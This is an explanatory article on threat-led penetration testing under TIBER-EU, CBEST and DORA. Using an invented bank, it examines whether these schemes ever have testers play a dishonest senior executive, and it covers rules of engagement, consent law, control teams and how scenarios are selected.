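# Do red-team and threat-led penetration tests ever play a dishonest executive?

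## What does a red team imitate, and who counts as an executive insider?

Organisations that depend on computers often pay people to attack their computer systems, so that they can find weaknesses before a criminal or a hostile state does. This is usually called *penetration testing* or *red teaming*. The European Central Bank (ECB) publishes a framework for such tests in finance, TIBER-EU, which twenty European countries have adopted, according to the ECB's *What is TIBER-EU?*. British financial regulators have run a similar scheme, CBEST, since 2014. Outside attackers, such as the North Korean hackers who attacked the central bank of Bangladesh in 2016, were part of the reason for these schemes. Whether testers ever play one of the organisation's own leaders depends on what a test is meant to imitate and on what a dishonest leader would do.

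### What each kind of test examines

In a penetration test, assessors mimic real attacks to find ways round the security features of an application, system or network, according to the *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* from NIST, the US standards institute. Most of the work is combining small flaws. For example, testers might get in through an unpatched web server, use a password stored on it to open a database, and find an administrator's details there. The organisation then receives a list of vulnerabilities, a rating of the risk and advice on closing them.

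NIST's glossary entry *red team exercise* defines the term as a simulated attempt to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes, made to assess the security of the organisation and its systems together. The attack is covert because it tests whether the defenders prevent, notice and stop it. *TIBER-EU*, by the central banks De Nederlandsche Bank and Deutsche Bundesbank, describes red teams that exploit technical flaws together with human weaknesses and physical ones, such as an open window or a turnstile that a person can jump.

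A threat-led penetration test is a red-team exercise run on live systems, with scenarios based on intelligence about the attackers the organisation has reason to fear. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act uses this term, while the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) calls it an "intelligence-led red team test". The ECB argues that ordinary penetration tests give useful detail about a single system, often in isolation, but don't show how a targeted attack would unfold across a whole institution, including its people, processes and technology. The exercise takes considerable effort, and the ECB expects an institution to run one about every three years.

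### One exercise, from scoping to report

In this invented example, a TIBER authority (in many countries the national central bank) has selected Kestrel Bank for a test. The steps and time limits below come from the ECB.

The test begins with a written notice. Kestrel sets up a *control team*, the few people inside the bank who know about the test and manage it. The authority assigns a *test manager*, an official who oversees the test and can refuse to recognise it. Everyone else who defends the bank, including staff at its outside suppliers, belongs to the *blue team* and doesn't know about the test. The test documents refer to Kestrel by a code name.

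Scoping and hiring may take six months. The control team lists the functions whose failure would materially damage the bank, as a rule of thumb no more than ten, and the systems that support them. For each system it sets at least one *flag*, an objective that the testers must reach. For the payment system, Kestrel chooses the ability to create and release a payment to an outside account. The bank's board approves the scope. Kestrel also hires a threat-intelligence firm and a red team, under contracts that forbid acts including blackmail and threatening or bribing employees.

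The intelligence firm then spends about four to six weeks researching the bank and profiling the groups that might attack it. It looks for leaked staff passwords, web addresses that resemble the bank's own and careless posts on social media. The leader of the control team picks three or more of the scenarios the firm proposes. The chosen scenarios must together threaten the availability of a service, the integrity of data and the confidentiality of information. One of Kestrel's scenarios is a criminal gang robbing the bank through its payment system. The red team needs another two or three weeks to turn the scenarios into a plan of attack.

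Active testing lasts at least twelve weeks. The testers send a clerk a convincing email, take over her laptop and move from machine to machine towards the payment system. They get stuck in the sixth week because the payment network is well separated from the office network. A real gang could keep trying for months, but the testers have a deadline, so the control team, with the test manager's approval, gives them a *leg-up*, in this case a working account on the payment network. The team records this so that no one later mistakes it for a break-in. The ECB lets control teams provide access, devices or information in this way, but advises against giving testers the flag itself or switching off security controls for them.

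When the attack ends, the control team tells the blue team about the test. The red team delivers its report within four weeks, and the blue team adds its own record of alarms and responses. Within ten weeks of the end of testing, the two teams replay the attack step by step. Kestrel then writes a summary and a repair plan, and the authority attests that the test followed the rules. The test has no pass or fail result. At Kestrel, the useful findings might be that the network separation worked and that the clerk's laptop sent out data for nine days before anyone looked.

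### Copying an attacker

The central idea is *adversary emulation*, in which testers adopt the goals and methods of a particular attacker or type of attacker. Security professionals describe those methods as tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), which NIST's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures* treats as three levels of detail in describing how someone behaves. Getting a first foothold in a bank is a tactic, and sending an employee a deceptive email is a technique that serves it. A procedure is more specific, such as emailing the payments desk in the name of the bank's travel agency, with an invoice attached, on the last working day of the month.

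De Nederlandsche Bank and the Deutsche Bundesbank add that each specialised group of attackers has a distinctive combination of TTPs, which testers use to emulate it. The choice of group depends on whether it wants what the bank has and is able to get it. The ECB asks testers to combine the methods of several relevant attackers and to improvise when they meet an obstacle, rather than re-enact an old case.

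Emulation therefore reproduces an attacker's actions and goals. The tester doesn't need to share the attacker's greed or grievance, but the attack must be one that someone else can carry out. A tester can emulate a gang of thieves because anyone with the right skills can send the gang's email and steal the clerk's password.

NIST also describes insider scenarios, in which testers start behind the firewall with some access already granted. Many practitioners now call this an *assumed-breach test*. Testers generally start with the access of a standard employee, or of a system or network administrator if the aims of the test call for it. NIST asks for worst cases, and its example is malicious action by administrators. NIST's guide mentions executives later, when it discusses social engineering (tricking people into giving information away), as valuable people for a tester to deceive.

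### The executive as target, as tool and as attacker

In *Defining Insider Threats*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. Its examples range from a repair worker with a badge to a person who knows the organisation's strategy and is entrusted with its future plans. By this definition, current and former chief executives are insiders. CISA says the threat may be unintentional, as when someone clicks on a link in a fraudulent email, or intentional, for gain or out of a grudge. It also describes collusion, in which an insider works with an outside party.

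The term "executive insider" covers several very different cases involving a senior leader, and discussions of "executive risk" tend to treat them as one. The cases differ in who intends the harm and in what the leader contributes to it.

In the *executive as target* case, someone attacks the leader. Kestrel's finance chief receives a message that appears to come from the bank's auditors, follows the link and types her password into a fake page. She is a victim, and the harm she has done is unintentional in CISA's sense.

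In the *executive as tool* case, someone else uses the leader's account or name. A thief might log in as the finance chief and approve a transfer, or phone a clerk in a synthetic copy of the chief executive's voice and demand an urgent payment. The leader may know nothing about it. Official guidance now addresses this kind of deception. CISA revised its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* on 9 September 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported, and the new material on artificial intelligence covers its use to manipulate or deceive employees, according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026).

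In the *executive as attacker* case, the leader intends the deception. Kestrel's finance chief secretly owns a consulting firm. She tells a clerk to pay its invoice today and promises the contract will follow.

Only this last person is an *executive insider* in the strict sense of a senior leader who deliberately misuses their own authority or access against the organisation or the public. CISA's definition is narrower because it is based on harm to the organisation. The definition here also includes a leader who orders staff to hide a dangerous fault from a regulator, even if that makes the company richer, at least for a while.

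The three are easy to confuse partly because one can turn into another. In a single theft, the finance chief may first be a target, when she gives away her password, and then a tool, when the thief uses it. They are also hard to tell apart from the records. Rex Booth, security chief at the identity-security company SailPoint, told SecureWorld that with legitimate credentials in use it is "incredibly difficult" to tell malice from a mistake or a compromised account. His company sells products for that problem, but his point holds, because when the finance chief's account approves a transfer, the log entry is the same whether she or a thief approved it.

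Calling to confirm a payment can stop a thief who is using an executive's account, but not a dishonest executive. Suppose a clerk, before paying, calls the finance chief on a number he already has. If a thief is using her account, she says she never asked for the payment, and the clerk stops it. If she is the attacker, she confirms the request and the clerk pays.

An executive who takes a bribe from an outside gang is an attacker with accomplices, which CISA would call a collusive threat. An executive under blackmail is harder to classify. She is a target in that she acts against her will, but she knows what she is doing and will confirm the order when the clerk calls. As far as the bank's safeguards are concerned, she behaves like an attacker, whatever a court might later decide about her guilt.

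### Access and authority

A leader who turns against the organisation can misuse both access and authority. *Access* is what the leader can reach in person, such as mailboxes, files, buildings and the approval button in the payment system. *Authority* is the power to get other people to act, by giving instructions, approving exceptions, setting budgets, and promoting or dismissing staff.

An executive insider's power often comes more from authority than from access to systems. A database administrator three levels down can usually read and change far more than anyone on the board, and by access alone would be the most dangerous insider a tester could play. But the finance chief can tell the payments desk what to pay, which the administrator cannot. She can also use her authority to get access, for example by telling the administrator to open an account for her, or to have him stop keeping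 a certain log. Her list of permissions doesn't show this authority, and she largely loses it on the day she leaves. A retired executive still has the knowledge that makes him an insider, but no longer has staff to direct.

An executive can misuse authority without breaking into any system, because the people who obey already have legitimate access. The red team at Kestrel spent weeks getting from a clerk's laptop to the payment system, whereas the finance chief only has to telephone the clerk. The clerk logs in from his own desk with his own password during office hours, and a colleague who has also heard from the finance chief gives the second approval. No one has planted malicious software, stolen a password or given an account privileges it should not have, so Kestrel's security staff could watch every machine in the building and see an ordinary payment.

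Other checks might still stop it. The clerk might refuse to pay without a contract, or an auditor might ask who owns the consulting firm. These checks apply to decisions and the people who make them, and they belong to a different part of the bank from the alarms the blue team watches. Some of the people who carry them out may also report to the finance chief, directly or through a manager.

The idea of a red team does not exclude such checks. The ECB counts people and processes among the things that a TIBER-EU test examines, and a tester who phones the clerk in the chief executive's voice is already testing how far the clerk will obey. But the call measures whether he can spot an impostor. A call from the real finance chief would test whether he will refuse an order he knows is genuine, from someone who can end his career.

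## Who approves a test and sets its rules of engagement?

The testers who took over the clerk's laptop at Kestrel Bank behaved much as thieves would have, but their attack was legal because the bank had agreed to it beforehand. Only people with authority over an organisation can give that agreement, so at least some of its leaders know about a test before it starts and have a say in what it covers.

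### Consent as the legal basis

Laws on computer misuse punish access without permission. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, access is unauthorised if the person has neither the right to control it nor the consent of someone with that right. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also depends on authorisation. Typing the same commands into the same server can therefore be legal for one person and a crime for another who lacks permission. In Britain, a well-meaning stranger who breaks into a bank's network and then reports the weakness has still broken the law.

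According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the guide for participating firms, the testing company must make sure it has permission to test the systems in scope, or it may breach the Act. The test cannot move past the hiring stage until the firm has confirmed to the regulator that the contracts are in place.

A threat-led test raises more legal questions than a scan of a web server. The ECB lists activities that need legal consideration, including collecting employees' passwords, searching the dark web for customer data, sending people into the organisation "under various guises" and deceiving staff by email, by telephone or in person. It expects a contract and the organisation's full consent to address many of these concerns, and it tells each organisation to have lawyers work out the remaining limits.

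Some of those limits depend on who can give consent. Kestrel can agree to an attack on its own machines, but it cannot consent to blackmail on the clerk's behalf or authorise an attack on a supplier's machines. The limit on suppliers' machines matters because banks outsource so much of their computing. The ECB recommends that banks write permission for testing into their contracts with suppliers.

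These laws pose less risk to Kestrel's dishonest finance chief than to a tester, because the clerk who pays her invoice uses his own access. Prosecutors would be more likely to charge her with fraud than with hacking.

### What the rules of engagement contain

Consent to "a test" would be too vague to protect anyone. NIST, in its technical guide, describes *rules of engagement* as detailed guidelines and constraints that both sides settle before a test starts. They give the testers authority to carry out defined activities without asking again each time. NIST's template for the document covers:

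- the purpose and scope of the test, its assumptions and limitations, and the risks
- the people involved on both sides and how to reach them
- the schedule, the places where testing happens and the equipment the testers use
- how the two sides keep in touch, and what they do if an incident occurs, including when to stop
- the target systems, and any that are off limits
- the methods the testers may use, both technical and non-technical, and how they must handle the data they find
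- the reports they owe
- a signature page

NIST calls for at least two signatures on the rules of engagement, one from the test team leader and one from a senior manager, such as the chief information officer or chief information security officer. At Kestrel, the rules might allow deceptive emails to staff but not to their families, cap any test payment at one euro, and give a mobile number that someone answers at any hour.

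In a TIBER-EU test, the testers and the organisation draw up the rules together and go through them with the test manager at a launch meeting. The testers' plan of attack must then list the methods they may and may not use, the ethical limits on deceiving staff, and the steps to protect people's privacy. If the plan includes a physical break-in, the ECB asks for safeguards such as formal consent.

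The ECB also lists acts that the contracts with the testers and the intelligence firm should forbid. Most protect the organisation's property and operations:

- destroying equipment without authorisation
- changing information in an uncontrolled way
- deliberately interrupting critical functions
- attacking systems outside the scope
- disclosing the results without authorisation

The others are the bans on blackmail, threats and bribes in Kestrel's contracts, which protect its staff.

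These last prohibitions mean that a test puts less pressure on an employee than a dishonest boss would. A tester may telephone Kestrel's clerk and pretend to be the finance chief. But telling the clerk that he will lose his job unless he pays the invoice is very close to a forbidden threat, and promising him a promotion is close to a bribe. A real finance chief can use both, and may not even need to mention them. The ban is still right, because the clerk has agreed to none of this and his fear would be real.

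### The Coalfire arrests

The best-known dispute over who can authorise a test began in Iowa, where the state's court administration had hired the security company Coalfire to test court buildings and systems. Shortly after midnight on 11 September 2019, two of its testers, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, got into the Dallas County courthouse in Adel and set off the alarm. When sheriff's deputies arrived, the two men showed them a letter of authorisation, and the deputies telephoned officials named in it, who confirmed the job. The sheriff then came and had the men arrested, arguing that the courthouse belonged to the county, so the state had no power to let anyone break into it.

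The two men spent about 20 hours in jail on charges of burglary and possessing burglary tools. The court administration said it had not intended the test to include forced entry, although the paperwork allowed picking locks. Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass and dropped them in January 2020. The men sued, and in January 2026 the county agreed to pay them $600,000. Because the case settled, no jury decided whether the state's officials could have consented to the break-in.

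Better rules of engagement would have helped with two problems here. First, the client and the testers understood their agreement differently. Second, and harder to fix, the people who signed had authority over the courts but perhaps not over the building. Even a genuine letter from a senior official can cover less than the testers believe.

The same question of authority arises inside a company. Kestrel's head of security can plainly authorise an attack on the network he runs, but it is less clear that he can authorise strangers to give orders in the name of the chief executive, who is his boss. A careful testing company would want a signature from someone more senior, and the more senior the signatory, the more likely it is that the leader being impersonated knows about the test.

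### Decisions in a TIBER-EU test

The ECB's responsibility matrix lists, for each task, who does the work, who is accountable for it, who gives advice and who is only informed. Under the matrix, Kestrel's board is involved from the start. The authority informs the *management body*, the EU's term for a board or its equivalent, when it sends the notice that begins the test. The management body then consults the test manager and appoints the leader of the control team.

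According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025), the board should delegate management of the test to this leader, who needs a mandate to "take full control of the testing process" and direct access to senior management. The job takes an estimated 10 to 30 hours a week during the attack. An organisation may hire an outsider for it, provided that person isn't also working for the testers or the intelligence firm.

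The leader then chooses the rest of the control team and keeps it as small as possible. The team needs people who know the bank's systems, people who can run a project and perhaps someone from a major supplier. It usually also includes one top executive, typically the chief operating officer, chief information officer, chief technology officer or chief information security officer. This executive is the most senior member, but is unlikely to lead the team and may do little from week to week. The executive is there so that the leader can refer difficult decisions upward without revealing the test to anyone new.

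If the blue team spots the intruders and concludes that a gang is inside the network, it might shut down critical servers or call the police. The control team needs someone senior enough to hear of this and prevent it, which is a good reason to choose from these four when the attackers come from outside. But these same executives direct the administrators, the logs and often the payment operation, so they are among the people best placed to misuse authority over systems. In a normal test, at least one of them knows about the test in advance.

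The control team then drafts the scope document and has to explain why if it leaves out a critical function. The management body should approve the document before the authority validates it. The management body is also accountable for the contracts with the testers, although the control team's leader hires them. The control team cannot hire a firm if the test manager finds that the firm does not meet the requirements.

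The board has less say over the attack itself. The control team's leader selects the scenarios, and the control team and the test manager approve the plan of attack. Under the matrix, the management body has no part in either decision, although it is accountable for the meeting where everyone discusses the plan. Kestrel's directors could therefore approve a test of the payment system without learning which criminals the testers will imitate or which clerk will get the first email.

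During the attack, the control team keeps the management body informed of progress and risks. The team can order a temporary or complete halt at any time if it fears damage to a system. The management body is also accountable for the summary and repair plan that follow the attack.

### Decisions in a CBEST test

In Britain the regulators take more of the early decisions. They choose which firms to test, and a firm that receives a letter telling it that it has been chosen has 40 working days to contact its supervisors. The regulators also propose which important business services the test will cover. The firm identifies the key systems behind those services and justifies its choice. The firm and the regulators then agree on what the testers should try to do to each system. The whole project takes 9 to 12 months on average.

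On the firm's side, an *executive sponsor* is accountable for delivering the test and signs off the final scope. The Bank of England doesn't say which executive this should be, so a chief executive could take the role. Below the sponsor is the control group, CBEST's name for the control team, made up of a few senior people at the top of the chain through which staff report security incidents. The Bank mentions the same four chief officers as the ECB but doesn't limit membership to them. The group appoints a coordinator, who must get the regulators' approval before adding or removing anyone.

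CBEST also has a responsibility matrix, which makes the sponsor accountable for almost every item, including the scope, the threat-intelligence reports, the plan of attack, the attack itself and the testers' report. The main exception is the decision to hold a test, which belongs to the regulator. So a CBEST sponsor is closer to the details than a director who only approves the scope of a TIBER-EU test.

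A director outside the control group might not learn of the test until it has finished. Members of the group are supposed to be the only staff who know about it, and the final intelligence reports stay within the group until the whole process is over. The testers' report includes a summary for the board and senior executives. The control group, like its European counterpart, can halt the test if it fears damage.

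### The EU's binding rules

TIBER-EU is voluntary for the countries that adopt it, but many large financial firms in the EU must now run such tests under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Under Article 26, reproduced in Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), firms that authorities identify must carry out a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. Article 27 sets standards for the testers.

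The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the details and closely follows TIBER-EU. By default, it covers firms including the largest banks, central counterparties (which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets) and payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion in each of the two previous years. An authority can excuse a firm whose importance or risks don't justify a test, but the firm's chief executive can't.

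The regulation also clears up an ambiguity in the ECB's framework, which limits information about a test to those who need it, "including the management body", but doesn't make clear how much the directors should hear. In Article 4, the Commission explicitly names the management body among those who may have access to information about a planned or ongoing test, along with the control team, the testers, the intelligence firm and the authority, all on a need-to-know basis.

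The Commission's list of prohibited acts in Article 7 is shorter than the ECB's. It covers destruction, uncontrolled changes, deliberate interruption, out-of-scope systems and disclosure, but not blackmail, threats or bribes. Ordinary criminal law still applies to those acts, but the ECB's clause also bans them in the contract itself.

### What a chief executive would know and could block

Neither the ECB nor the Bank of England assigns a role to the chief executive by title. The last two columns of this table are therefore inferred from the roles they do describe, assuming that the chief executive sits on the management body, as chief executives usually do.

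| Decision | Who takes it | Would a chief executive know? | Could a chief executive block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to hold a test | The authority, or the organisation if the test is voluntary | Yes in TIBER-EU; probably in CBEST | Only a voluntary test |
| Who leads the control team | TIBER-EU: the management body. CBEST: the control group, with the sponsor accountable | Yes in TIBER-EU; in CBEST, certainly if sponsor | Could push for an ally |
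| Who else is on the team | The leader or the firm, subject to checks by the test manager or regulator | Possibly | No formal veto |
| What the test covers | TIBER-EU: the management body approves and the authority validates. CBEST: regulator and control group agree, and the sponsor signs | Yes in TIBER-EU; in CBEST, certainly if sponsor | Could delay approval or argue for less, but the authority can object |
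| Which scenarios and methods to use | TIBER-EU: the control team's leader selects the scenarios; the team and test manager approve the plan. CBEST: the control group accepts the plan after the regulator's review, with the sponsor accountable | Not necessarily, unless sponsor | No formal vote, unless sponsor |
| Whether to give a leg-up | The control team, with the authority's agreement | Probably not | No formal vote |
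| Whether to halt the attack | The control team | Probably, through progress reports | Not directly, but could lean on the team |
| Whether to refuse recognition | TIBER-EU: the test manager | Yes, when it happens | No |
| What to repair | The firm, with the authority reviewing the plan | Yes | Could starve repairs of money |

A test designer should worry more about what the chief executive knows (third column) than about what he can forbid (fourth column). The chief executive can forbid something outright at only a few points, and the authority usually has a say as well. But in a TIBER-EU test he almost certainly knows that the test exists and which functions it covers. If he is stealing through the payment system, he can stop for the months of the test and start again afterwards.

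The table doesn't show informal influence. Everyone on the control team works for the bank or for someone it pays, and most of them report indirectly to the chief executive. He can influence the scope without a vote on it if the control team's leader guesses what he would prefer and acts on that guess.

### Why leaders approve the test

Still, there are strong reasons to ask leaders for approval. Testers work on the live systems that pay salaries and settle trades. The ECB warns of crashes, interruptions of service, and the loss, alteration or disclosure of data. If Kestrel's payments stop for a day because a tester made a mistake, customers and supervisors will hold the bank responsible. The ECB says explicitly that the organisation is responsible for the test and its risks. It would be strange for a project manager to accept those risks without the board's knowledge.

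The Commission similarly considers that, because of the dangers to live systems, the management body may need to be told about the risk controls and, in particular cases, to approve them. It also requires external testers and the intelligence firm to carry insurance against misconduct and negligence. The ECB wants contracts to protect the parties, for example by settling who compensates whom, and someone must have the authority to bind the bank to these terms.

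A leader's approval doesn't always spoil the result. If the testers imitate a criminal gang, it's important that the staff who watch for alarms don't know about the test, but it matters little that the chief executive does. Even a test that imitates a dishonest chief executive could work with the real one's knowledge, because it examines whether the clerk and the people around him refuse an improper order, and they still wouldn't know about the test. The real chief executive could even make the telephone call himself, if he agreed to play a thief in his own bank. But his knowledge would ruin any attempt to find out whether he actually is one.

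### The test manager and other checks

In TIBER-EU, the main safeguard against a firm making its own test too easy is the test manager, who is independent of the control team. The test manager validates the team's membership and any later changes to it, so Kestrel's chief executive could not quietly fill the team with friends. The control team must hand over any information about the test on request. The ECB also strongly encourages authorities to assign different officials to oversee a test and to supervise the bank, so that the bank stays willing to learn from the test.

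The test manager's strongest power is to invalidate the test. The ECB's examples of grounds include a strong indication of "foul play" by anyone involved, a loss of secrecy or quality, and the organisation or its testers compromising the test deliberately or through gross negligence. The test manager should warn the control team's leader as soon as there is a risk of invalidation, so that the team has a chance to fix the problem. If that fails, the authority gives no attestation, and authorities in other countries won't recognise the test. The bank may still continue the test for its own benefit.

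This is a real but narrow deterrent. It is strongest under DORA, where a firm without the attestation has failed to show that it met a legal duty. The test manager can refuse to recognise a bad test but doesn't run the test and isn't accountable for its results. Foul play would cover a chief executive who tips off the blue team, but it would be harder to apply to one who approves a sound test that simulates outside hackers while hiding a fraud that no hacker would think of.

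The EU rules also let an organisation use its own staff as testers only in exceptional cases, with the test manager's approval and evidence that it has avoided conflicts of interest. DORA bars significant banks from using internal testers at all and requires other firms to bring in external testers for at least every third test. Kestrel's executives therefore cannot rely on testers whose pay and promotion they control, although they still choose and pay the external testing company.

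CBEST relies more on the hired companies, which must tell the regulator if they suspect the firm of manipulating the process to get a better result. The Bank of England's examples are leaving vulnerable or important systems out of the scope, telling the security staff about the test, altering the final reports and putting undue pressure on the hired company for a good outcome. The firm must also report manipulation by its testers to CREST, the industry body that helps accredit them. A testing company that reports its client may lose that client, and perhaps others who hear of it, so this check depends on the company valuing its accreditation more than the business it could lose.

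## Do TIBER-EU, CBEST and similar schemes provide for a senior leader as attacker?

Neither TIBER-EU nor CBEST requires testers to play a dishonest senior leader or lists one among the attackers they might imitate. CBEST encourages firms to simulate malicious insiders but doesn't specify their seniority. TIBER-EU is flexible enough that a determined bank could probably get a senior-leader scenario approved, although most of its steps make sense only for an attacker who starts outside the bank.

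This is partly a deliberate choice. The ECB wrote its framework to check whether banks can withstand technically competent, well-resourced and persistent attackers. Kestrel's finance chief, who has a clerk pay invoices from a firm she secretly owns, needs no technical skill. Such tests are infrequent, so it is reasonable for them to imitate hackers who could stop a country's payments before they imitate a thieving director. But a leader can also do the kind of damage the framework is meant to prevent, for example by telling an administrator to switch off the checks on the payment system.

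### How an attacker gets onto the list

If a member of Kestrel's control team proposes the dishonest finance chief as one of the attackers, the proposal goes first to the threat-intelligence firm, which follows the ECB's *TIBER-EU Targeted Threat Intelligence Report Guidance* (2025).

The firm starts from the scope document. Kestrel also gives it an overview of the business, including its shareholders, board and executive management, recent attacks on it, planned mergers and any clients who might interest a foreign intelligence agency. Executives come up again, at least by implication, when the firm considers which staff an attacker might target because of their jobs or privileged access. The guidance therefore treats leaders as background information and possible victims, and doesn't cover what they could do to the bank themselves.

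In some countries the firm also works from a national report on threats to the financial sector, which the ECB expects to cover geopolitical and criminal threats. DNB's *TIBER-NL Implementation Guide* says the central bank gets help with the Dutch report, where possible, from the civilian and military intelligence services, the national cyber security centre and the police high-tech crime team. These bodies are good sources on foreign states and hacking gangs, but not obvious ones on embezzlement by company directors.

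The intelligence firm then lists categories of attackers and particular attackers within them, and ranks them by their intent and capability to attack the bank or one of its functions. The ECB allows a profile to describe a specific individual, a group or a "generic class", so a profile of a dishonest senior executive would be valid.

Such an executive should rank high on capability, because she can get a payment made by asking for it. The ECB also asks how sophisticated an attacker's techniques are, how fast the attacker adapts and how well they know the financial sector. The finance chief would rate poorly on technique but very well on knowledge, because few criminals know Kestrel's payment process as well as she does.

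Intent is harder to show. The ECB wants evidence for an attacker's motives and gives the example of an invented hacking group working for a hostile state. In the example, the group has put a payment processor in a neighbouring country out of action for two weeks, and the state has ordered it to look for a way into European payment institutions. An analyst can support a profile like this with earlier attacks, because the same group attacks one victim after another. A dishonest finance chief usually steals only from her employer, and she may have no record until someone catches her.

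If the intelligence firm found signs that the real finance chief was stealing, Kestrel should start an investigation and keep her away from the test. A profile that named her without evidence would be an accusation. The generic class avoids both problems because the firm could support it with court cases against executives at other banks, without saying anything about the current finance chief. This is probably the only way to include a leader as the attacker and meet the ECB's evidence requirement.

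A senior leader's profile would be close to those in the ECB's worked example, which maps two organised criminal groups and one state-backed group against three functions of a bank. The criminal groups want to steal money from asset management, make fraudulent transfers through the payment system and sell customers' personal data. One of them also wants market-sensitive information. The state-backed group wants confidential information and the means to monitor its opponents. The example doesn't include a dishonest finance chief, but she could have the same motive as the criminal groups for attacking the payment system.

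### The duty to explain exclusions

The guidance also tells the intelligence firm to explain why it has left out other attackers or categories of attacker. This looks like the simplest way to raise the question of senior leaders as attackers, because the firm would have to give a reason for leaving them out.

In practice the duty is weaker than that. The ECB doesn't list the categories a firm must consider, so the firm can choose its own. If it lists states, criminals and activists, it can explain why it dropped the activists and never mention anyone inside the bank. If it does list insiders, it might cover them all in one sentence, for instance by saying that the bank checks the background of new staff and limits what each account can do. These are reasonable answers about a clerk, but they hardly apply to the finance chief, who can ask for exceptions to the limits.

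A test manager could make the duty more useful. The intelligence report needs the test manager's approval, and the European Commission expects test managers under DORA to have the skills to challenge what testers propose. The test manager at Kestrel could ask for a separate explanation of why the report leaves out senior leaders. The firm might reply that it has no evidence of intent, or that auditors already cover the risk, and the test would go ahead without a leader scenario. But the bank would have a written reason that its board or a supervisor could dispute, whereas otherwise there might be no sign that anyone had considered its leaders.

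### From a longlist to three scenarios

The firm then writes a longlist of outline scenarios, generally at least six, which together must target every function in scope. The ECB wants the scenarios to be varied enough for the control team and the test manager to have a proper debate. It also tells the firm not to rely on historical data alone and to use its "creative freedom" to forecast what an attacker will try next.

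That freedom has limits. According to the ECB, scenarios should be based on real cyber-attacks and focus on what is realistic rather than theoretically possible. Fraud by executives is realistic, but it is unclear whether it counts as a cyber-attack when a clerk pays an invoice from his own desk, with his own password, because his boss told him to.

One answer would be to rewrite the scenario so that the leader's orders reach the computer systems. The finance chief could have an administrator open an account for her on the payment network and stop keeping one of the logs, then change the bank details of a genuine supplier. This would give the scenario a system, a flag and actions that the blue team could detect, making it much more like the others on the longlist. But it would leave out the simplest form of the fraud, in which she tells the clerk to pay and touches no system herself.

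The control team's leader then selects at least three scenarios. The main considerations are:

- what the intelligence firm recommends, and how far threat intelligence supports each scenario
- what the test manager thinks
- whether the testers consider the scenario feasible
- the bank's size, complexity and risk profile
- strategic matters, such as which scenarios earlier tests used

The ECB adds other factors, including how much noise a scenario will make, how much the attackers' motives differ, and any learning goals the bank has set.

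A scenario with a senior leader as the attacker would meet some requirements more easily than others. It could satisfy the requirement that at least one scenario threaten data integrity, since a false invoice puts a false entry in the accounts. It would also need little activity that defenders might notice. But the intelligence firm would have to recommend it over gangs and states with long records of attacks, because the ECB wants scenarios drawn from the profiles with the highest threat scores. The testers would also have to explain how they could carry it out without being the finance chief.

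Kestrel's best argument would be that the bank could list, among its learning goals, finding out whether staff challenge an improper order from a superior. The ECB doesn't restrict what a bank may want to learn, so this is a legitimate reason to prefer the leader scenario over a third gang. But the bank still has to ask for it, and the person who chooses is normally an employee, who would be casting one of his own superiors as the thief.

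### Giving an order is missing from the catalogue of techniques

For each attacker, the intelligence firm must describe its likely methods using the latest version of ATT&CK, a public catalogue published by MITRE, an American non-profit. ATT&CK groups techniques under tactics, which are an attacker's immediate aims.

The ECB gives the example of a state-backed group that wants sensitive data. Its tactic is exfiltration, or getting data out of the network. Its technique is automated exfiltration, in which a program moves the files. The procedures come from real malware. Machete sends collected files to remote servers, and USBStealer copies them to a removable device.

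If the firm tried this for the finance chief and her invoice, several entries in ATT&CK would describe part of the fraud. *Financial Theft* describes the result. *Valid Accounts* covers an attacker who uses a legitimate login, but here the clerk uses his own login and believes he is doing his job. *Impersonation* is the closest match, because it covers an attacker who poses as a trusted person to get the victim to do something, such as send money. But the finance chief isn't pretending to be anyone. ATT&CK appears to have no technique in which a real superior gives a real order.

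That is understandable in a catalogue of how intruders behave on computer systems. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense also runs a separate knowledge base of methods used by insiders, but it concentrates on what they do on IT systems and draws heavily on ATT&CK's own techniques, such as copying files to a USB stick or a private cloud account. An executive's telephone call to a clerk would not fit naturally into it, though data theft by an administrator does.

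The gap makes a leader scenario harder to write up but doesn't rule it out. The ECB tells testers to be flexible and to use other methods when they need to. The intelligence firm could cite *Impersonation* as the nearest entry and explain the difference. However, the detailed version of each chosen scenario must refer to MITRE's techniques, so a scenario whose main step has no entry will look less well founded than the others. The firm might also replace the leader's order with something that has an entry, such as a thief using the finance chief's stolen account, which is a different attack.

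### Scenario-X

TIBER-EU requires scenarios to rest on threat intelligence, with one exception. At most one of the selected scenarios may be a *scenario-X*, which can use methods nobody has yet seen in a real attack. For that scenario, Kestrel would not need a profile showing that finance chiefs are likely to attack it.

Whether a dishonest leader can be the attacker in scenario-X depends on which of the ECB's two descriptions of it the test manager follows. In its guidance on intelligence reports, the ECB says that scenario-X should be "based on anticipated developments of the threat landscape" and fitted to the bank. Executive fraud fits that description poorly because it is an old threat. In the main framework, which is broader, the ECB notes that a scenario might be very relevant to a bank even though threat intelligence doesn't support it, and it lets scenario-X explore future or "otherwise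 relevant" attack vectors. A dishonest leader easily fits this wording.

Kestrel could also satisfy the stricter version with a little thought. Suppose the bank plans to cut costs next year by moving approval of all large payments into the finance chief's own department. A scenario about what a dishonest finance chief could do under the new arrangement would be forward-looking and specific to Kestrel. The bank would also get the results while it could still change the plan.

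If the bank hasn't chosen a scenario-X during the intelligence phase, the control team, the test manager and the testers can also agree to convert an existing scenario into one during the attack. The details can stay open until then. Kestrel could start with the criminal gang that robs the payment system, see how the testers get on, and later replace the gang with someone who has the finance chief's authority.

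But there is only one such place, and a leader scenario would have to compete for it. The ECB introduced the place with new and creative hacking methods in mind, for instance when the usual ones are unlikely to reach a flag. Security staff will usually have a new technique they want to try, and the testers have been hired for their skill with such techniques.

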